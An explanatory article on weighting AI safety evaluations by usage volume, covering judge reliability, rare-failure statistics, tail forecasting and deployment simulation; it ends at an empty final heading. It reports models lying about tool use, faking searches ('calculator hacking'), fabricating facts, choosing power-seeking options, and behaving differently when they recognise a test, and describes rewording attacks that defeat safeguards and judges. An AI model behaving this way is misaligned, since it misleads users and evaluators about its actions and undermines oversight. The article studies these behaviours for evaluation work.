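# Weighting AI safety evaluations by how widely and how deeply a model is used

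## What a per-prompt safety score measures and what it leaves out

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model produces output that could cause harm, such as instructions for making a weapon. Most such tests concern large language models, which are programs that write text in answer to text. Evaluators usually summarise the result as the percentage of test prompts on which the model produced the unwanted behaviour, called the per-prompt failure rate. When the prompts were written to defeat the model's safeguards, researchers call it the attack success rate.

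A failure rate of this kind describes how a model behaves on one prompt. It leaves out how many prompts the model will answer after release, how many people will send them, and which files, accounts and tools the model can access when it answers. These are all aspects of exposure, the amount of contact through which a hazard can do harm. Epidemiologists and insurers routinely weight hazards by exposure. Whether people who assess AI models should do the same depends partly on what they can conclude from the usual score alone.

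### How evaluators arrive at a failure rate

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of its effects on people, decisions or connected systems. To measure effects, researchers might run an uplift study, which compares how testers do at a task with and without the model. Such studies are hard to standardise because testers differ in expertise and even in mood. The per-prompt failure rate measures outputs, which are easier to test.

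Evaluators begin with a prompt set, perhaps a few hundred requests for help with explosives, hacking or dangerous biology. They send each prompt to the model, sometimes more than once because the model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request one time and comply the next. A judge then labels each answer as a failure or not. People can do the judging, but with thousands of answers evaluators nearly always use software, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general-purpose chat model with written grading instructions. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of answers.

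Each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The reported rate estimates the average of these probabilities over the prompts in the set, so it depends on which prompts are chosen. Suppose a model complies with 1% of blunt requests for dangerous information and 20% of requests framed as fiction. An evaluator would report 1% using only blunt requests, 20% using only fictional ones, and 10.5% using an equal mix. All three rates are correct for the prompts tested, but none measures how often the behaviour occurs among real users, whose requests are mostly harmless.

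*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare models. In 81% of them, the designers tested only for risks they had defined in advance, such as toxic language or known attacks, and only about a third documented their blind spots. The paper recommends calling the result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because "probability" invites people to apply the figure to untested situations.

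### How much the judge matters

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, published in June, Gao (2026) checked four automated judges against human labels. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Gao used 596 model responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three annotators had labelled each response, and Gao took their majority vote as the truth. One judge was HarmBench's dedicated classifier, and the other three were small, open, general-purpose models.

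A judge's recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Gao's counts imply that the annotators called about 270 of the 596 responses harmful, and we can use that figure to calculate the failure rate each judge would have produced.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
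| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Every row uses the same set of responses. The three general-purpose judges had recall between 0.06 and 0.65, and the weakest would have reported a 45% failure rate as 3%. When Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful response, without changing the rest, between 39% and 88% of these judges' correct verdicts flipped to harmless. The added sentence barely affected the dedicated classifier, but an attack that used the classifier's published weights flipped 21 of 30 verdicts.

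Gao used one dataset, did not tune the grading instructions and tested no frontier model as a judge, so the very low recall figures are weak evidence about the best current practice. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators and compared them with human labels on 600 responses, many of them from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The combination agreed with the human labels 89% of the time but missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. Anyone who relied on it would understate the jailbreak rate in biology by roughly a third.

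Evaluators can also agree on most responses but disagree on most of the successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight evaluators scored the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's Llama models to an automated attack. All eight judged 918 responses to be failed attacks and 10 to be successful. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that humans had labelled as successful attacks. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. For one judge that graded on a five-point scale, raising the cutoff from three to five lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

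A bad judge can change how models rank, because its errors can differ from one model to another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn and colleagues, draws on 6,442 human-verified labels and concludes that model judges do only slightly better than chance, on average, in adversarial evaluations. An attack may seem stronger only because the judge wrongly counts more of its failures as successes.

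Gao proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. This works when harmful answers are about as common in the new test as in the set used to measure precision. It doesn't work for rare failures. If a judge wrongly flags only one harmless answer in a thousand and a model fails once in 100,000, then among a million answers the judge would flag about 1,000 harmless ones along with the 10 real failures, and the reported rate would be about a hundred times too high.

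### From failure rate to expected harm

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, exposure, severity and risk. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a frayed cable or a model's tendency to give dangerous medical advice. Exposure is the amount of contact with the hazard, so people have almost no exposure to a frayed cable in a locked room. For a language model, one can count exposure in queries, users, user-days or connected systems. Severity is how much harm a single failure would cause. Risk combines severity with likelihood, and Yu and colleagues follow engineering practice in treating it as the product of the two.

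Likelihood needs a unit, though. A failure can be very unlikely on any one query and close to certain over a day of queries. Writing the exposure out separately removes the ambiguity:

**expected harm = opportunities × probability of failure × harm per failure**

For a chatbot, the opportunities are the queries it answers in some period, the probability is the share of those queries on which it fails, and the last term is the average harm per failure. The result is an average, so it doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A thousand small injuries and one rare disaster can give the same result.

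A per-prompt score estimates only the middle term, and does so well only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Yu and colleagues show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk after accounting for how often the relevant situation arises in real use. Most benchmarks also omit the last term. Of the 210 reviewed, 79% reported a proportion of passes and fails as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. It is possible to estimate all the terms, if crudely. The same review does so for a medium-sized platform and calculates an expected liability in the order of $10,000 a year.

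Suppose a hypothetical Model A fails on 1 prompt in 100,000 and answers 1 billion prompts a day, so it fails 10,000 times a day. A second hypothetical model, Model B, fails on 1 prompt in 500 and answers 200,000 prompts a day, so it fails 400 times a day. B's failure rate is 200 times higher, and a leaderboard that ranks models by failure rate would put it below A. But A produces 25 times as many failures a day because it answers 5,000 times as many prompts.

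Severity could reverse the ranking again. If a typical failure of B did 25 times as much harm as a typical failure of A, the two models would do equal total harm, and above that ratio B would do more. Such a gap is quite possible if, say, B gives dosing advice in hospitals and A mostly writes emails.

Someone who sends 20 prompts a day can expect about 15 failures a year from B, but only about one every 14 years from A. Assuming equal severity, aggregate risk (the harm expected across everyone exposed) is higher with A, while individual risk (the harm expected for one exposed person) is much higher with B. A person choosing a chatbot has good reason to care about individual risk, and an official responsible for a whole population has good reason to care about aggregate risk.

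### How many queries the largest services answer

Model A's billion prompts a day is well within the range of real services. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a DoNews report based on a Bloomberg story. A month earlier, Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that the service grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, so the Gemini figure isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one.

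Figures for queries are older and less complete. In July 2025 OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion eight months earlier, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's own usage study, as summarised by Search Engine Journal, gives nearly the same total for that month, with 700 million weekly users sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If that rate has not changed, 1.2 billion users now send about 4.4 billion messages a day. The figure may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using the service more often over time.

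Fry also gave a figure that allows a rough cross-check: ChatGPT's "search-like queries" now come to about a fifth of Google's volume. Southern (2026) explains in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Gizmodo put Google's volume in 2025 at an estimated 14 to 16 billion searches a day, and a fifth of that is about 3 billion ChatGPT queries a day of this kind alone. OpenAI has not said how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*), so the estimate is accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

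Chat apps are also only part of the traffic, because other companies' software calls the same models through programming interfaces. Rijo reports that Google's interfaces alone were handling nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute in October, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, but this figure can't be converted into a number of users or queries.

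At 4.4 billion messages a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 44,000 failures daily. Such calculations need caution because a service can run several models at once, while a safety score applies to only one of them. A model's reach is the number of people who directly interact with it in a given period, so ChatGPT's audience is an upper limit on the reach of any single model within it.

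Even so, models in public use can differ in query volume by factors of thousands, far more than the errors judges make. In Gao's data, a very poor judge was off by a factor of 15, and the eight evaluators of the Llama responses differed by a factor of four. For ordinary harms, an assessor with a mediocre judge and a rough idea of usage may therefore rank models by expected failures more accurately than one with a perfect judge and no usage data.

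### What a weight would be for

Anyone who accepts this still has to say which decision the weight should inform. It could help decide what to test first, how much evidence to require, or whether to permit release, and the weight would have to meet very different requirements for each.

Usage estimates need the least accuracy when they are used to set testing priorities. An institute with few staff and many models to test can sort the models by approximate usage, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will seldom change the order much. When it does, the institute loses some weeks of testers' time.

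A regulator needs an actual number to decide how much evidence to require. Suppose it wants assurance that a model produces fewer than 100 failures a day. Model B gives 200,000 answers a day, so testers would have to show a failure rate below 1 in 2,000. For model A they would have to show a rate below 1 in 10 million, which no test of a few thousand prompts can do directly. The regulator tolerates the same number of failures from both developers, but A's developer has to provide far more evidence. Neither model would pass as it stands, because B would have to fail a quarter as often and A a hundredth as often.

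The most contentious use of the weight is in deciding whether a model may be released. Two models that behave identically could receive opposite answers because one has more customers, and an unsafe model could be approved because hardly anyone uses it. Wide use also multiplies a model's benefits, which the formula for expected harm leaves out. And the regulator would have to decide before release, when query volume is only a forecast. ChatGPT's daily prompts grew two and a half times in eight months, so a permission based on the first figure would have been out of date within the year.

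## Query volume: how rare failures become frequent

Suppose a model fails on a share p of queries, and a failure on one query has no bearing on the next. The model gets through one query safely with probability 1 − p, and through n queries with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 1,000 queries, 63% over 100,000 and more than 99.99% over a million. Beyond a million queries this chance can hardly rise, so the expected number of failures, n × p (queries times failure rate), is more informative.

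A test can easily miss failures that will be routine after release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly complies with one prompt in 100 million. A test set of 1 million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while 10 billion real prompts would contain about 100.

### What a clean test can rule out

If an evaluation finds no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety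 signals* explains.

By this rule, 3,000 clean tests allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, a service answering 100 million queries a day would produce 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, since 0.1% is only the upper bound, the highest rate the tests can't exclude. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the level the hypothetical regulator wanted for Model A, testers would need 30 million clean tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does the same calculation for a rate of one in a billion and gets three billion clean runs.

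Public test sets are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight of them, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. A clean run on that set gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. Kaur argues that this is good evidence about common failures, since 299 clean prompts are enough to exclude a rate of 1%. It is almost worthless for rare failures, because a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts would pass the 2,100-prompt test 98% of the time.

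The main obstacle to a bigger test is judging the answers accurately, rather than cost. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) puts the cost of generating and judging 11,250 responses at about 95 cents. At that rate, 30 million would cost about $2,500, and a large developer could afford a hundred times as much. But even with only one false alarm per thousand answers, people would have to check 30,000 flagged answers before calling the test clean.

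Testers would also need 30 million unrelated prompts. In practice they write prompts from templates or reuse the same ones, and a model that handles one prompt well will probably handle its near-copies well too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which answers within a group of related prompts always agree, so the group counts as a single observation. The usual correction estimates the effective number of independent tests by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within a group.

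*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was 0.171, so the responses were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. With the same degree of correlation, 3,000 clean tests would be equivalent to about 580, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.5%. Kaur warns that using a corrected sample size in the formula is only an approximation, but related prompts always make a clean result weaker evidence.

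### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Repeating a prompt adds little variety to a test, but it lets testers estimate the prompt's elicitation probability, which they can't do from a single pass or fail. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt, and the two disagreed for about 7.5% of prompts.

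In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B generated only the most probable word at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

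Some of these "harmful" answers may be judging errors, and even rare errors add up when each request is sampled this many times. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure was 18%, which suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was considerably lower, at least on Olmo's answers.

Sampling on this scale is slow, so Angell and colleagues also developed a faster method. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

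### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, uses elicitation probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. An elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces a particular behavior. Two prompts may both fail to elicit dangerous instructions on the first try, though one would succeed once in 50 attempts and the other once in a trillion. The forecast depends on this difference, which an ordinary test doesn't measure.

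Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, in effect the strength of the best jailbreak that anyone will send. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. They also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

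**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

This is the formula from the start of the section, except that each query now has its own probability. Jones and colleagues call it "aggregate risk", a narrower meaning of the term than the total harm expected across everyone exposed. This risk can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability.

All three depend on the few most dangerous queries, most of which won't be in the test set. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous they will be as follows:

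1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as the query gets closer to reliable failure.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score is about a 1-in-1,000 event and the tenth about 1 in 100.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries scoring above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability.

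The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume this is true of elicitation scores, so they call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the 1-in-1,000 query 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the method assumes it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. The 1-in-10,000 query would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the 1-in-100,000 query about 1.7%. Although no query in the test came close to failing regularly, a deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include one that fails about once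 in 60 attempts.

### How well the forecasts work

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as assistants. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

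When the Gumbel-tail method used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), against 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

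An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is surprisingly large if 72% of forecasts were off by less than 1. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method is usually roughly right, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact, because this takes little compute. Answers that stated the same fact in other words didn't count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated the fact, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The team also wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. They forecast how likely the worst prompt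 was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned option, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each. They used 30% of the resulting prompts as a test set and accurately forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%. This was an easy test because the forecast covered little more than twice as many prompts as the test set, and all the prompts were variants of the same 309 requests.

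Schwarzer and Niekum ran a harder test of such forecasts. They took real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

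Their explanation is that the line can only describe the kinds of prompt in the test set. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts had been optimised by an algorithm to extract a secret password. These were far more dangerous than any prompt on the line. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast can also be too low if the tail curves upwards. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. In a small model, this cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three.

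An offensive first word is a mild failure, and the largest of these models is small by current standards. Still, the result casts doubt on longer extrapolations. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's estimated 4.4 billion messages a day would mean extrapolating more than six orders of magnitude. Those billions of messages will also include kinds of prompt that no tester thought of.

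### Turning a failure rate into a number of incidents

Broadwater's method, accelerated prompt stress testing, is named after the engineering practice of exposing electronics to heat and vibration to make them fail sooner. Broadwater sampled each prompt up to 100 times, calculated the average failure rate p, and multiplied it by the expected query volume Q to get the expected number of failures, Q × p. The method does not involve forecasting unseen prompts.

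The test ran 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models. When Broadwater sampled each prompt only three times, two of the models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 samples per prompt, their results were very different, and the size of the gap depended on what counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
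|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma often talked around a harmful request without refusing it, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6% of its answers. Each model's failure rate depends on whether such answers count as failures, and an assessor who multiplies that rate by a billion queries also multiplies the effect of that choice.

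Broadwater attributes the contrast with the earlier scores to the deeper sampling, but this can't be the whole explanation, because extra samples make an average more precise and don't bias it up or down. Under Broadwater's scoring scheme, Gemma's results from 100 samples give a score of about 0.88, well below 0.978. Something else, perhaps the judging, must have differed between the two runs.

The formula for the average number of failures holds whether or not failures are independent, because expected values add up either way, though Broadwater also presents it as an approximation that assumes independence. Dependence affects when failures happen. A thousand expected failures might arrive a few at a time, or all in one afternoon after a faulty update, which is the kind of loss that worries insurers. The formula for the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, does require independence,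 and it overstates that chance when failures cluster.

Q × p is valid only if p describes the same queries that Q counts. Broadwater's prompts all came from risk categories, so Gemma's 19,504 failures per 100,000 apply only to traffic consisting entirely of such requests. If one real query in a thousand fell into these categories and the rest were harmless, the figure would be about 20 per 100,000. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring the failure rate on real traffic.

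### Ordinary volume and attack volume

Total traffic is the right multiplier for accidental failures, such as a wrong drug dose or an invented legal citation, because any user can run into one without trying. Misuse grows instead with the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. If a service doubles in size by attracting people who want help with homework, it will have about twice as many accidental failures but no more successful attacks.

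Each wrong dose can hurt another patient, so the expected number of failures is a reasonable guide to the harm. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon, however, may need only one good answer, and a second adds little, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success. If each attempt works with probability 1 in 1,000, a persistent attacker has a 63% chance of success after 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance after 3,000.

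Few attackers would simply repeat the same request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. An attacker would need about a million attempts on average with the original wording, but only about five with that rewording.

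Skilled attackers also learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each chosen in light of the last answer. The exposure is then the number of campaigns, and the failure rate is the share of them that succeed.

Counting this way means each trial takes more work but is far more informative. Kaur imagines a red team (a group that attacks a model to test it) whose campaigns succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign by this team would be as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test set used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. To replace these invented success rates with real ones, a developer would have to try its red team on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur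 finds that developers almost never report how often the team succeeds.

The two kinds of volume also call for different test prompts. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A clean result on such prompts puts no limit on accidental failures in ordinary use unless there is some other reason to think the two are connected. The prompts may still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing test sets.

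## Prevalence: measuring how often a model misbehaves in real use

Prevalence is the share of real conversations or outputs in which an unwanted behaviour occurs. Evaluators can multiply it by query volume to estimate the total number of occurrences. They can't do this with a failure rate on difficult prompts, which may be hundreds of times higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in April, gives both figures for harassment. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy about 18% of the time on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, it broke the policy in an estimated 0.056% of replies, a rate about 320 times lower.

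That factor isn't stable enough for evaluators to convert one figure into the other, and the two can even move in opposite directions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked both for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about non-violent crime rose from 11.4% to 16.3%, while the rate in real use fell from 31.0 to 23.6 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt in this category but still gave 11.4 bad replies per 100,000 in real use.

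### How content platforms sample what people saw

Social media companies need the same kind of figure for the posts they show. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that Pinterest runs every day. They define prevalence by views:

**prevalence = views of violating items ÷ views of all items**

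A violating post that nobody sees adds nothing to this figure, and one with a million views counts a million times.

Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless posts. Pinterest is instead more likely to sample posts that have many views or high risk scores from its existing safety models. It then corrects for this by weighting, so that a post ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much, and the estimate still describes what people saw. A poor risk score widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the result. For the three policies Dobi and colleagues report, using risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations into a sample of the same size.

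A language model labels the sampled items, and people recheck some of them. Its accuracy on test items was within about 3% of human reviewers'. Where label errors matter, Dobi and colleagues suggest a standard correction from medical screening:

**true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)**

Here r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose it flags 0.20% of views, r is 90% and f is 0.10%. The true prevalence is then about 0.11%. If f were 0.15%, the prevalence would be about half that, so when violations are rare, the correction needs an accurate estimate of f. Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and monitor r and f for changes.

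Counting user reports would take less work than measuring prevalence, but at Pinterest prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some people don't report content they went looking for. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can judge the method but not the numbers.

Weighting by views matters less for chatbots, because a chatbot's reply usually has one reader. Oversampling risky conversations could still help developers measure rare failures, and Williams and colleagues propose it as a way to improve their own method. Timing is a harder problem, because Pinterest measures what people have already seen, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the prevalence of misbehavior in a model the public hasn't used yet.

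### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, forecast prevalence with a method they call deployment simulation:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. Pick a user message at random, keep the conversation up to that point, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
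4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle the grading instructions for each, and measure the share of replies that show it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, grade live conversations in the same way and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour, of which eleven were harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the live results, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

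When the live rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Only 13 of these cases were in categories that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts. The simulation predicted 12 of them correctly (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not show any change.

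The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Over 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is running. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the live rates, and assuming that each behaviour would stay at GPT-5.2's rate gives about 0.87.

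The simulation was more accurate than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average, contrary to what Williams and colleagues had predicted. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer can't know in advance which behaviours those will be. The simulation was also more accurate than estimates from difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of content. The team doesn't treat that finding as confirmed, because it had to correct an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

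| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

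The simulation very accurately predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which anyone relying on the old rate would have missed. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Where the errors came from

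To trace the errors, the team reran the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations now matched real use, so any remaining gap between simulated and live rates had to come from the artificial environment. The difference between this run and the original forecast showed the effect of using older conversations.

Differences from the live environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of that environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch it has since fixed.

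Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files and websites that have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the team wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, using a judge model to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the second model was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections.

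Realism also matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the samples from traditional evaluations. Later results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) are less reassuring. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in the simulation, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags on the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, but this check would miss any suspicion that a model didn't put into words.

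### What the simulation leaves out

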